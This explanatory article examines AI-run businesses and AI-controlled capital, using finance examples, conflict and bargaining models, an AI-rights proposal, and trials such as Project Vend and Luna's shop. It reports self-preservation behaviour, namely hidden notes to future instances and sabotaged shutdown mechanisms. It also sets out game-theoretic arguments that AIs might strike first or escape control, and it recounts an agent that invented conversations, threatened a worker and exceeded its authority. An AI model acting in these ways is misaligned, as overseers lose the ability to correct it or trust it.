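# How markets would change if AI agents ran businesses, held capital and competed to survive

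## What AI-run businesses and AI-controlled capital are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as buying, setting prices or signing contracts. An AI-run business is one in which an AI agent makes the daily decisions, whoever owns it. AI-controlled capital is money or productive assets that an AI agent decides how to use. Both exist on a small scale. In 2026, AI agents managed a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase could let an agent trade with their money. In all of these cases, people or human-owned companies own the business or the money. Lawyers and economists have begun to discuss the ownerless business, in which no person or human-owned company has a right to the profits or the power to replace the manager.

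How much that would change depends on what owners do now. This is clearest in a small business, such as an online candle shop (the figures are invented).

### The money in one shop

The founder puts in $20,000 of savings and borrows $30,000 from a bank. The savings are the shop's equity, or owner's stake, and the loan is its debt. In an ordinary month the shop sells 600 candles at $20 each, for revenue of $12,000. Candles, postage, advertising, software and interest cost $10,500, leaving a profit of $1,500. The bank is owed only interest and repayments, so the profit goes to the founder. This makes the founder the residual claimant, the party that receives what is left after a business has paid its costs and debts.

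Now suppose the shop has a bad year. Much of the stock does not sell, the shop's assets are worth only $22,000, and it still owes the bank $30,000. The shop is insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay its debts. In this case, its balance sheet shows that its debts exceed its assets. A shop with a warehouse full of valuable candles can also be insolvent if it lacks the cash to pay a bill when it falls due. Bankruptcy is the legal procedure for dividing an insolvent business's assets. Here, the bank receives the $22,000 and loses $8,000, and the founder loses the whole $20,000. If the founder set the shop up as a company, the founder loses no more than that because of limited liability, the rule that owners can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its unpaid debts.

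Limited liability also changes which risks look attractive. If the assets are worth $31,000 against the same $30,000 debt, the founder has $1,000 left to lose. A wholesaler then offers a speculative batch that is equally likely to make or lose the business $15,000. On average the business gains nothing. But the founder gains $15,000 if the batch sells and loses only $1,000 if it doesn't, because the bank absorbs the other $14,000. This is one reason lenders ask for security or require owners to keep a minimum of equity in the business.

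The founder supplies capital and takes the profits. The founder can replace a bad manager and decide when to close the business, ideally while its assets still cover its debts. A hired manager who wants to keep the job has a reason to keep the business open past that point.

### From adviser to ownerless business

AI can serve this shop as an adviser, which is an ordinary use of software. It reads the sales figures and recommends a winter price of $22, which the founder accepts or rejects. The founder is still the manager, and nothing about the equity, debt or profit has changed.

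Suppose the founder then stops approving each step. The agent sets prices, orders stock and answers customers, with access to the company card, and the founder checks in once a month. AI agents already manage businesses for human owners. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company also handed a Stockholm café to an agent called Mona. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs helped with the San Francisco shop's lease and permits, and still formally employs the staff on guaranteed pay and steps in when needed.

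Whether an AI agent gives advice about capital or manages it can depend on how the user sets it up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Coinbase users can ask an agent for a single recommendation, have it make one trade a day for a week, or give it an investment thesis and let it run a strategy alone. An agent that runs the strategy controls the capital, but the user still owns the account and its gains and losses.

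The founder can withdraw further by making the shop a legal entity that owns stock and signs contracts in its own name. The agent manages it, and the founder only puts in money and waits for distributions. Unlike a large company, whose shareholders are also mostly passive, the shop has no human directors. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) proposes such companies, with an AI agent as manager and a single "member" supplying the capital. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) calls that member "broadly analogous to an equity owner". The proposal is still a draft, and WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that legislators expect to consider it when they return in January 2027.

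One firm, ClawBank, claims to have come close without a new statute. According to its account, repeated by the crypto news site Unchained, its agent Manfred formed a US company, obtained a federal tax number and held an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. Filing the papers involves much less than running the company, and it doesn't settle who owns it. In a later ClawBank demonstration, two agents agreed a contract for a logo, but the firm's founder said he had given them the goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something.

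The final case is a business with no human owner. If the candle shop's founder died without heirs and the agent kept selling candles, the monthly $1,500 would stay in the shop's account because no person would have a right to it. There was no confirmed business of this kind in late 2026, and the argument that one would be lawful relies on a gap in existing rules. In EastMojo's *How would laws apply to AI* (2023), scholars of AI and law pointed out that several US states do not require humans to oversee a limited liability company (LLC), a common legal form for small businesses, and that some permit an LLC with no owner, for example after all the partners have died. They argued that one permissive state might be enough, because courts apply the rules of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, though they thought legislators had probably never had AI in mind when they wrote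 these laws. Even if the statutes allowed such a shop, it would still need a bank and suppliers willing to deal with it. Delaware's draft closes the gap for its own new companies by requiring a company that loses its only member to dissolve.

### Why an agent may not maximise profit

Economists usually predict what a shop will do by assuming that it maximises profit. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, explains why this assumption can mislead when applied to AI agents. It accepts that agents seem to suit the assumption unusually well, because developers build them to achieve objectives with the actions and information available.

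Suppose the founder instructs the agent to make the shop as profitable as possible. What the agent does also depends on how it was built. The developer first trained a neural network to predict the next word in a text, then trained it further to give answers that human raters score highly or that fit a set of written principles. Filters and standing instructions, which users generally cannot see, may also change the output. Nobody can determine the resulting goals by inspecting the network. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty to incomplete contracts, because a designer cannot specify everything that a reward should count, just as an employer cannot specify every situation that an employment contract should cover. They write that agents optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

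An agent running the candle shop might be so eager to please customers that it gives discounts until the shop makes no profit. An agent whose instructions measure success by this month's sales might increase them in ways that ruin the shop's reputation. Training a model for one purpose can also change its behaviour in other situations. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

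The evidence on how agents choose is mixed. Several of the experiments in the survey found that language models behave as if they maximised expected utility, consistently picking the option with the best average outcome by their own preferences. Other work disputes that the models have stable preferences at all. Models also did poorly on tests of economic skill. The best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic settings, and in a 2025 test almost all models did barely better than guessing on profit-maximisation problems. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent could run a shop today. The argument from incomplete instructions still applies to stronger models, because a more capable agent may pursue a badly stated goal more effectively.

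AI agents differ from human managers in some ways that favour the owner. Most people dislike work and firms spend money on supervising them, whereas a designer can in principle build an agent that has no wish to shirk. What one agent learns can pass to all its copies, but so can its mistakes. If a thousand candle shops use the same agent, an error that one human manager in a thousand might have made appears in every shop at once, and the shops' errors no longer cancel out.

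### What survival can mean

A shop survives if it keeps trading. For the agent that manages it, survival could mean that the shop keeps trading, or that the agent's current copy keeps running, with the shop's history in its memory and access to its accounts. It could also mean that the model or its instructions are copied into other shops.

The business, the running copy of the agent and the agent's design can easily have different fates. If the founder replaces the agent with a newer model, the shop stays open but the old copy stops running. If the shop goes bankrupt, the developer may still sell the same model and instructions to five thousand competitors, spreading the agent's design. An agent might also spend the shop's last cash on computing to keep itself running while the business fails. Some experiments deliberately make agents earn the money they need to keep running.

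A business can also survive without making a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which reposts a local newspaper's account of a visit to Luna's shop in September, has "No Customers" and "Losing Money Fast" in its headline. The founders of Andon Labs had told Observer that they wanted to learn what the agent could handle, and owners with that aim can keep a loss-making shop open until the money runs out. A business can also stay open under a manager that forgets its own policies. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

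An agent may or may not act to preserve any of these things. Hadfield and Koh point to safety tests from 2025 in which a Claude model, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself, and in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. These tests show that the behaviour can occur, but they don't measure how often an agent running a shop would do the same.

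AI agents could keep making more agents without any such motive. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and the market cannot perfectly distinguish them from machines that work as intended, so prices fail to steer resources to useful production. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The result comes from a stylised model and depends heavily on the assumption that the mutants are hard to tell apart. A founder would presumably notice the candle money going into ever more agents and stop it, but an ownerless shop has nobody to do this.

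### Four questions for every case

When the candle shop went bankrupt, the founder lost $20,000 before the bank lost $8,000. A shop without an owner may have retained profits to absorb losses, but once those are gone, further losses fall on lenders, suppliers and anyone the shop has harmed. Hadfield and Koh discuss making a registered person or company legally accountable for everything an agent does, but note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. Their alternative is to let people sue the agent itself, which works only if the agent has assets in its own name that a court can seize.

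When an ordinary company closes, it pays its creditors and gives any remaining assets to its owner. If a company has no owner, those assets have no obvious recipient, and nobody gains by closing it while there is still something left to divide.

Whether an owner can dismiss the agent running a business affects which behaviour is rewarded. An owner who dismisses unprofitable managers rewards profit, or at least whatever the accounts record as profit. If nobody can dismiss the agent, the businesses that remain after some years are those that didn't run out of money. They may have survived by serving customers well, hoarding cash or leaving others to bear their costs.

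The founder of the candle shop can spend the $1,500 profit on rent or a holiday, but in an ownerless shop the profit stays in the business and the agent decides what to buy with it.

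## Trade, war and the cost of losing

An agent that controls a shop's profit can spend it on better candles, lower prices or faster delivery, or on taking something a rival already has. The simplest way to compare these choices is to imagine two agents that can either trade or fight over one stock of resources.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, when the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash. A lawsuit that costs both sides more than the disputed sum would count. Economists who model fighting usually start with a narrower idea, a contest in which each side spends resources to win a prize and doesn't get them back, whoever wins.

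### Fighting over a fixed prize

A contest success function is a formula that converts each side's spending into its chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock developed the standard example to study lobbying for political favours. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side wins with probability x / (x + y).

Suppose two equally capable sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If both spend 10, each expects 50 − 10 = 40. If one spends 20 instead, it wins two times in three and expects about 47. Its rival has the same reason to spend more. They stop when one more unit of spending adds only one unit to expected winnings. For a side that spends x against a rival that spends y, the gain from an extra unit is 100y / (x + y)², which equals 1 when both spend 25. Each then expects 50 − 25 = 25. Together they have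 spent half the value of the prize, and a peaceful split would have given each side 50.

How much the two sides waste depends on how reliably extra spending wins. In the general formula, the first side's chance of winning is xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ), where x and y are the two sides' spending and m measures the decisiveness of the conflict. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 67% of the time if m is 1, and 94% of the time if m is 4. Equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 each spend 25 × m when m is 2 or less, so at m = 2 their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

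Other success functions give different predictions. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared Tullock's ratio with a formula based on the difference between the two sides' spending. Under the ratio, a side that spends nothing against an armed rival is certain to lose. Under the difference formula, it keeps some chance of winning, so staying unarmed can be sensible. Stergios Skaperdas later worked out the assumptions behind each formula. The ratio applies when doubling both sides' spending leaves the odds unchanged, and the difference formula applies when adding the same amount to both sides' spending leaves them unchanged.

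### When fighting takes resources from production

In Tullock's model, the prize exists before anyone fights for it. In Hirshleifer's main model, the two sides also have to produce what they fight over, so each divides its resources between production and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, and a contest success function determines each side's share. A side that moves resources from production to fighting therefore gets a larger share of a smaller pool.

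Take a richer agent with 80 units of resources and a poorer one with 20, and let each unit spent on production add one unit to the pool. Solving the model for two levels of decisiveness gives these incomes:

| | Richer agent | Poorer agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting resources | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Income when m = 1 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| Income when m = 4 | 41.8 | 7.6 | 49.4 |

When m is 1, the poorer agent puts everything into fighting and ends up with more than it started with. It gives up little by producing nothing, because most of the pool comes from its rival. Hirshleifer named this the paradox of power. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) explains that poorer contenders have a reason to fight harder, and that the richer side gains only if conflict is decisive enough. In the example, the richer side gains when m is 4.

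The same three economists had tested the model in the laboratory for *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998). They ran 24 experiments with 279 people, and the results supported the paradox. This is good evidence that the incentives in the model affect people. It is much weaker evidence about AI agents, which may not pursue their own income, or about conflicts in which the loser cannot compete again.

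The example also shows why a peace that leaves everyone with what they have may not last. The poorer agent has only 20 but would get 24.7 by fighting. Both agents would prefer a 65–35 split to a fight, but that split rewards the poorer agent for being able to cause damage. If a law prevents fighting, the richer agent doesn't have to give the poorer one anything.

### What the loser loses

A side defeated in war may lose all its resources and the ability to try again. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein include this risk in their account of conflict between people and AI. They argue that an attacker who leaves an opponent able to recover invites a devastating counterattack, so each side has a reason to ensure that the other cannot recover from any attack.

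Bankruptcy is much milder than defeat in war. When the candle shop failed, the founder and the bank lost money, but somebody could still sell the candles. The customers could buy elsewhere, and any staff could look for other work. Limited liability protected the founder's other property, so the founder could start again.

Some value disappears when a business closes. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) tracks individual pieces of equipment from aerospace plants that closed during the 1990s. The equipment sold at a substantial discount to its replacement cost, even after allowing for age, and the discount was larger for more specialised equipment. Other aerospace companies bought a larger share of it than they did of new equipment, and they paid more than outsiders did. Closing the plants and selling their contents took several years.

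An earlier version of *Displaced Capital* reports that equipment leaving the industry sold for only a third of its estimated replacement cost. At that rate, a machine that would cost $90,000 to replace sells for $30,000. Part of the $60,000 difference is a real loss, because a machine built to shape aircraft parts is less useful in a furniture factory. Part may also be a bargain for a buyer with few competitors. The economists' model includes both effects by making prices depend on how specialised the equipment is and how many buyers there are. Workers can lose in a similar way when their skills fit only the industry they have left.

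### What an AI-run business would leave behind

There is little direct evidence on the resale of assets from failed AI-run businesses, but the aerospace results suggest that an asset should keep more of its value if many other businesses can use it.

Rented computing is the easiest resource to reuse. If the candle shop stops paying, the provider can rent the same processors to a hospital or a games company the next day. Little is wasted, although the shop's creditors get nothing from the processors because the shop never owned them. Sales records and customer lists are more specialised. Another candle seller might pay well for them, but a furniture shop would pay less, and privacy law or promises to customers might prevent the sale.

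A contract can be an asset or a burden. A contract to buy wax below the market price is valuable if the supplier lets someone else take it over. A lease like the one on Luna's shop is worth having only if a new tenant wants the premises at the same rent.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A small shop would probably rent its model, so the developer would keep the weights if the shop went bankrupt. A business that owned specially trained weights could sell them several times, because copying them costs almost nothing, but each sale would create another competitor for the buyers and so lower the price. The agent's notes about suppliers and regular customers may be worth more to the shop's next owner than the weights.

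Bankruptcy is closer to defeat in war for an agent whose own copy stops running when its money runs out, and such an agent may take long-shot risks as its balance approaches zero. A proposal in *Against Coercion* (2026) would protect the agent from this outcome. The paper argues that AI systems should own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, and that these rights should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. Presumably, creditors could not seize this property and lenders could not accept it as security, so the agent might find it harder to borrow. It would also need somebody to pay for the electricity to run its processors.

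### What keeps rivals in a market

Two candle sellers can be fierce rivals without having to defend their warehouses, because the law protects their property, courts enforce their contracts, and force and theft are banned. If one seller cuts its price from $20 to $18, the other may lose customers, but each buyer saves $2. If the sellers fought instead, whatever they spent on fighting would be lost.

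Property rights alone aren't enough for most trade. Salib and Goldstein show why with a sale in which one party has to act before the other. Each gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. A party that takes the goods without paying, or the money without delivering, gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Both can see this in advance, so the sale doesn't happen. Under contract law, a party that breaks the agreement must pay damages and legal costs, so one-sided cheating leaves each party with 2. Both sides then perform, because performing gives them 3.

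This remedy requires a court that can identify the party at fault and take something from it. But courts are slower than software, and an agent may break thousands more agreements before a judge has heard the first case.

AI could also make enforcement easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI systems could monitor agreements, mediate and search for compromises that people would miss. But competitors may adopt AI to gain an advantage, and the paper warns that delegating decisions to agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict.

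Markets still contain contests. Two shops may each buy advertising that only cancels out the other's, and two companies may spend heavily on the same patent dispute. The law limits what the winner can take, though. A winning shop may get most of the customers, but it can't empty the loser's bank account or stop the loser's founder from opening another shop.

### Why bargains fail when power shifts

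If fighting destroys resources, both sides should be able to find a settlement they prefer to war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20% of the total and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both would accept any division that gives each more than that. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why wars still happen. One cause he identified is private information, because each side may hide or exaggerate its strength. Another is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Robert Powell extended the work on commitment by showing how a large, rapid change in relative power can make war rational even when both sides know all the facts.

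In a two-year example, an established side and a growing side share an income of 100 a year. A war destroys 20% of all income from then on, and the winner takes the rest. The established side has a 90% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance next year.

If the established side attacks now, it expects 90% of 160, or 144, and the growing side expects 16. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave the established side 160 over the two years and the growing side 40. But even if the established side takes all 100 of this year's income, the growing side must hand over another 60 next year to complete the deal. By then the growing side could expect 72 from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep only 40 and could be relied on to hand over at most 28. The established side can therefore count on no more than 128 from peace, which is less than 144, so it attacks now.

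The growing side might sincerely want the deal, but it can't commit itself to keeping the deal when it is stronger next year, and no court has the authority to hold both sides to it. People who deal with AI systems whose abilities are improving could be in the position of the established side. They would have a reason to act early, and the AI systems would have a reason to expect them to.

### Turning conflict into repeated trade

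Salib and Goldstein's main argument is that private law could change these incentives. They consider AI systems that can make long-term plans, have goals that differ somewhat from people's, and are strong enough to make a fight risky for both sides. Under current law, such a system is property that its owner may delete or retrain, which gives the system a reason to resist. The online essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that systems in this position have reasons to deceive people or strike first.

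In the model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and fighting back against an attacker brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful.

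A ban on deleting AI systems could prevent a revolt only under some payoffs. If it raised the AI's payoff from obeying people to 1,500 and left people with 3,500, the AI would do better by obeying than by fighting, and people would do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone. But if an unprovoked attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because people would have to give up at least 1,000 to prevent a revolt, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they get from ignoring the AI. People could also withdraw the protection later, and the AI would know this.

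Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights, and Delaware's draft would extend them to companies that agents manage. An AI system could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, keep what it earned and sell something else the next day. A contract between humans and AI systems that forbids war would be of little use, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But they could enforce each small sale in court, and the prospect of future sales would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

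In the model, each sale is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than an attack would have brought, and further sales add to that.

The result depends on how much the parties value future sales. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and write that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of sales needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each sale is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d today, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. With one sale a day, the parties could discount future sales by about 20% a year and trade would still prevent an attack. With one sale a month, the limit is less than 1% a year. A risk that the other side will soon break off trade has the same effect as discounting.

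The model also fixes the value of an attack at 5,000, no matter how long the two sides have traded. In practice, trade that makes both sides richer gives each more to seize, although a war would also destroy more.

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than war, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting. Economists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. If trade brings 5,001, a side should choose it only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade brings 10,000, a 17% chance that the other side will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could use law to show that they intend to trade. Granting AI systems the rights early, while the systems are still weak, would make that intention believable because people would be giving up profits they could have kept.

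Some evidence also suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general mechanism, but the groups involved had broadly similar abilities, and neither was likely to stop needing the other within a few years.

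### If one side stops needing the other

Property rights let an AI system accumulate wealth, which it can use to become more powerful. A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an online essay that defends Salib and Goldstein's proposal, objects that the AI economy might grow until people became irrelevant to it and easy to ignore. The speed of that growth depends on how much capital AI systems come to hold, but it would weaken the bargain by making trade with people worth less to the AI. If a sale to people is worth 0.3 to the AI instead of 3, it takes 16,667 sales to match the value of an attack, and if a sale is worth nothing, no number of sales is enough.

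*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares the AI's payoff from confrontation with its payoff from peace. If the payoff from confrontation is lower, mutual trust can be an equilibrium. If it is equal or higher, the only equilibrium is for people to try to shut the AI down and for the AI to fight.

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would need to be extraordinarily powerful to have nothing to gain from trade. They rely on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least by doing a task. Their example is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She hires an accountant who takes twice as long but charges only $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain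 its computers while it does more valuable work.

An AI can copy itself, so it may not be limited by time. Salib and Goldstein expect the limit to be computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, the AI can save them by giving some work to people, who can live without advanced chips. But people need energy to survive, so if energy is scarce, an AI that is more efficient than people would do better by taking the power supply for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in this case.

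Continuing to trade doesn't guarantee people good terms. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models how people and AI divide the gains from trade as a bargain. If the AI has strong bargaining power and doesn't care about human welfare, people can end up below the model's baseline even when the AI depends on them completely. They may accept this because conflict would leave them even worse off. The paper also formalises the commitment problem, in which parties that can't bind themselves in advance negotiate the next agreement after the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power have changed. People may not know how capable the AI has become by then.

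Salib and Goldstein also reply that the law can attach duties to the rights. It could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, and require them to report how they use their computing power. An AI with property has something to lose if it breaks these rules. Because a violation might cause no immediate harm, the penalty would have to depend on how much it helped the AI escape control. People could also make sure that AI systems would stand to lose a lot from conflict. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time would help, as would a way to halt the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

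These measures would have to keep working as the AI became richer and had more to gain from evading them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights could turn a conflict that people might have won into a later one that they would lose. They still favour granting rights because, in their model, conflict is almost certain without them, so rights can at worst delay it. That argument depends heavily on the starting payoffs. They note that one could also model the situation without rights as a stag hunt, in which peace would already be possible.

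The model also treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Thousands of agents running competing businesses would need protection from each other, and *Against Coercion* gives this need as one reason for them to remain loyal to a legal system that grants them rights. The reason is weaker if most of the businesses use copies of one model and those copies coordinate easily. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, along with any general right to privacy or self-improvement. Under the limit on copying, an agent that ran one candle shop well might need permission before a copy of it could run a second.

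## Shops and companies run by AI so far

An agent has to run one shop well before anyone needs to decide whether to let a copy of it run a second. At a minimum, the shop's revenue must cover its stock, rent, wages and the fee for the AI model. Whatever remains is the operating profit.

Unpaid labour can make that profit look better than it is. Suppose an agent runs the candle shop and reports the usual $1,500 a month, but the founder still spends 40 hours a month correcting its orders and calming customers. Paying an assistant $30 an hour to do this would cut the profit to $300. Publicity can have a similar effect. If 100 of the month's 600 candles went to people who had read about the shop and were curious, they account for $2,000 of the revenue, and many of them will come only once. A company that sells AI software may also accept losses on a shop that newspapers write about.

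Almost all the figures from real trials come from the operators themselves or from screens in their shops, and they are unaudited.

### Project Vend

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending-machine business. (A later version, Vending-Bench Arena, makes several agents compete, which gives them a chance to coordinate prices.) Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the purpose of Vending-Bench was to find out whether a model can keep working for days or weeks without human help. In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same thing with real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

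The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Its manager, nicknamed Claudius, was a copy of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on the office chat system. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. For physical work it emailed Andon Labs, which charged by the hour. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without making this clear to Claudius.

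Claudius was good at finding products. When an employee asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. Another employee asked, as a joke, for a tungsten cube. Others then wanted metal objects too, and Claudius started a pre-order service for unusual goods. It also refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

The agent was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to bear the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and kept charging after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

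Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. On an item that costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, that discount turns a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. When an employee questioned the offer, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop lost money over the month, and the steepest fall in its value came from buying metal cubes. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

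On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, which lasted about a day and did little damage in an office shop.

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and better tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still had to go through a person to buy anything. The operators also required it to check the price and delivery time before answering a new request. Prices rose and waits became longer, but both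 were more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the changes that helped most.

Giving the agent a boss was less useful. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set sales targets and reviewed financial decisions, which needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale, not just part of it as a discount would. In one message it set a quarterly target of $15,000, reported revenue of $2,649.20 and got the difference wrong by about $64. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the agent it supervised, so it had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, did better,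 perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Opening cash balance from the operators | Continued from the first phase, with more machines |
| Duration | About a month | Several months, up to December 2025 |
| Profit or loss | Loss | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Human help | Restocking and supply by Andon Labs | Restocking, approval of purchases, rescue from bad deals |
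| Who would absorb a failure | The operators | The operators |

The business grew to three cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. This is the best result from any of Andon Labs' trials, but it is not a full operating profit. Anthropic's reports give no cost for the model, the office space or the staff time spent on the shop, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". That support included stacking shelves and stopping the agents from doing things that no shop should do. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trade in onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a job guarding the fridge at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire.

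The improvement also depended on the customers, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for deals. When the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run the same kind of test, the reporters persuaded the agent to give away its whole stock, as Slashdot recounts. By mid-2026 the office machines were running so smoothly that Andon Labs called the operation "almost boring", according to Clubic's *Ces anciens de Microsoft vont racheter une société*. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that OpenAI and xAI also have machines in their offices. Office shops like these have customers nearby and don't have to earn enough to pay rent.

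### A shop and a café with rent to pay

Luna's shop in San Francisco and Mona's café in Stockholm have to find their own customers.

| | San Francisco shop | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100,000 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) |
| Duration | Open since April 2026 | Open since April 2026 |
| Profit or loss | $60,000 left in September | 18,486 kronor left in June; still unprofitable in November |
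| Human help | Two full-time staff at the start, plus Andon Labs for legal and personnel matters | Baristas, plus a local Andon Labs employee for the till and technical problems |
| Who would absorb a failure | Andon Labs, as tenant and employer | Andon Labs or a company it controls |

The shop sells books, candles, games and snacks. Luna hired the staff, found painters and a contractor, and chose the stock. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and that it once left the shop closed for three days because it had scheduled nobody to work. Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely but expected better models to make it possible during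 the lease.

Luna estimates that the shop needs sales of about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. That is roughly $15,000 a month, and half of it would go to the $7,500 rent. The other half would have to cover the goods, two full-time workers and the model, so the estimate looks low.

The shop's published balance probably also leaves out some costs. When a reporter from the local news site SFGate visited in September, screens in the shop showed $60,000 remaining, so Luna had lost $40,000 in a little over five months. Rent for five months is $37,500. If that came out of Luna's budget, wages, fittings, stock and model fees together exceeded sales by only $2,500. Yet according to the same report, reposted by Slashdot, revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the small units of text by which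 developers charge for using a model. Andon Labs most likely pays some of the bills separately, in which case the shop's true loss is larger than the screens suggest.

Human labour is easier to see, as the staff unpack deliveries and look after the sales floor. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. SFGate's reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, with the clerk standing there, and found this slower than buying it from him. Unlike the founder's 40 hours, the clerks' work is paid. But if they make many of the decisions, a profit would not be evidence that the agent could run the shop without them.

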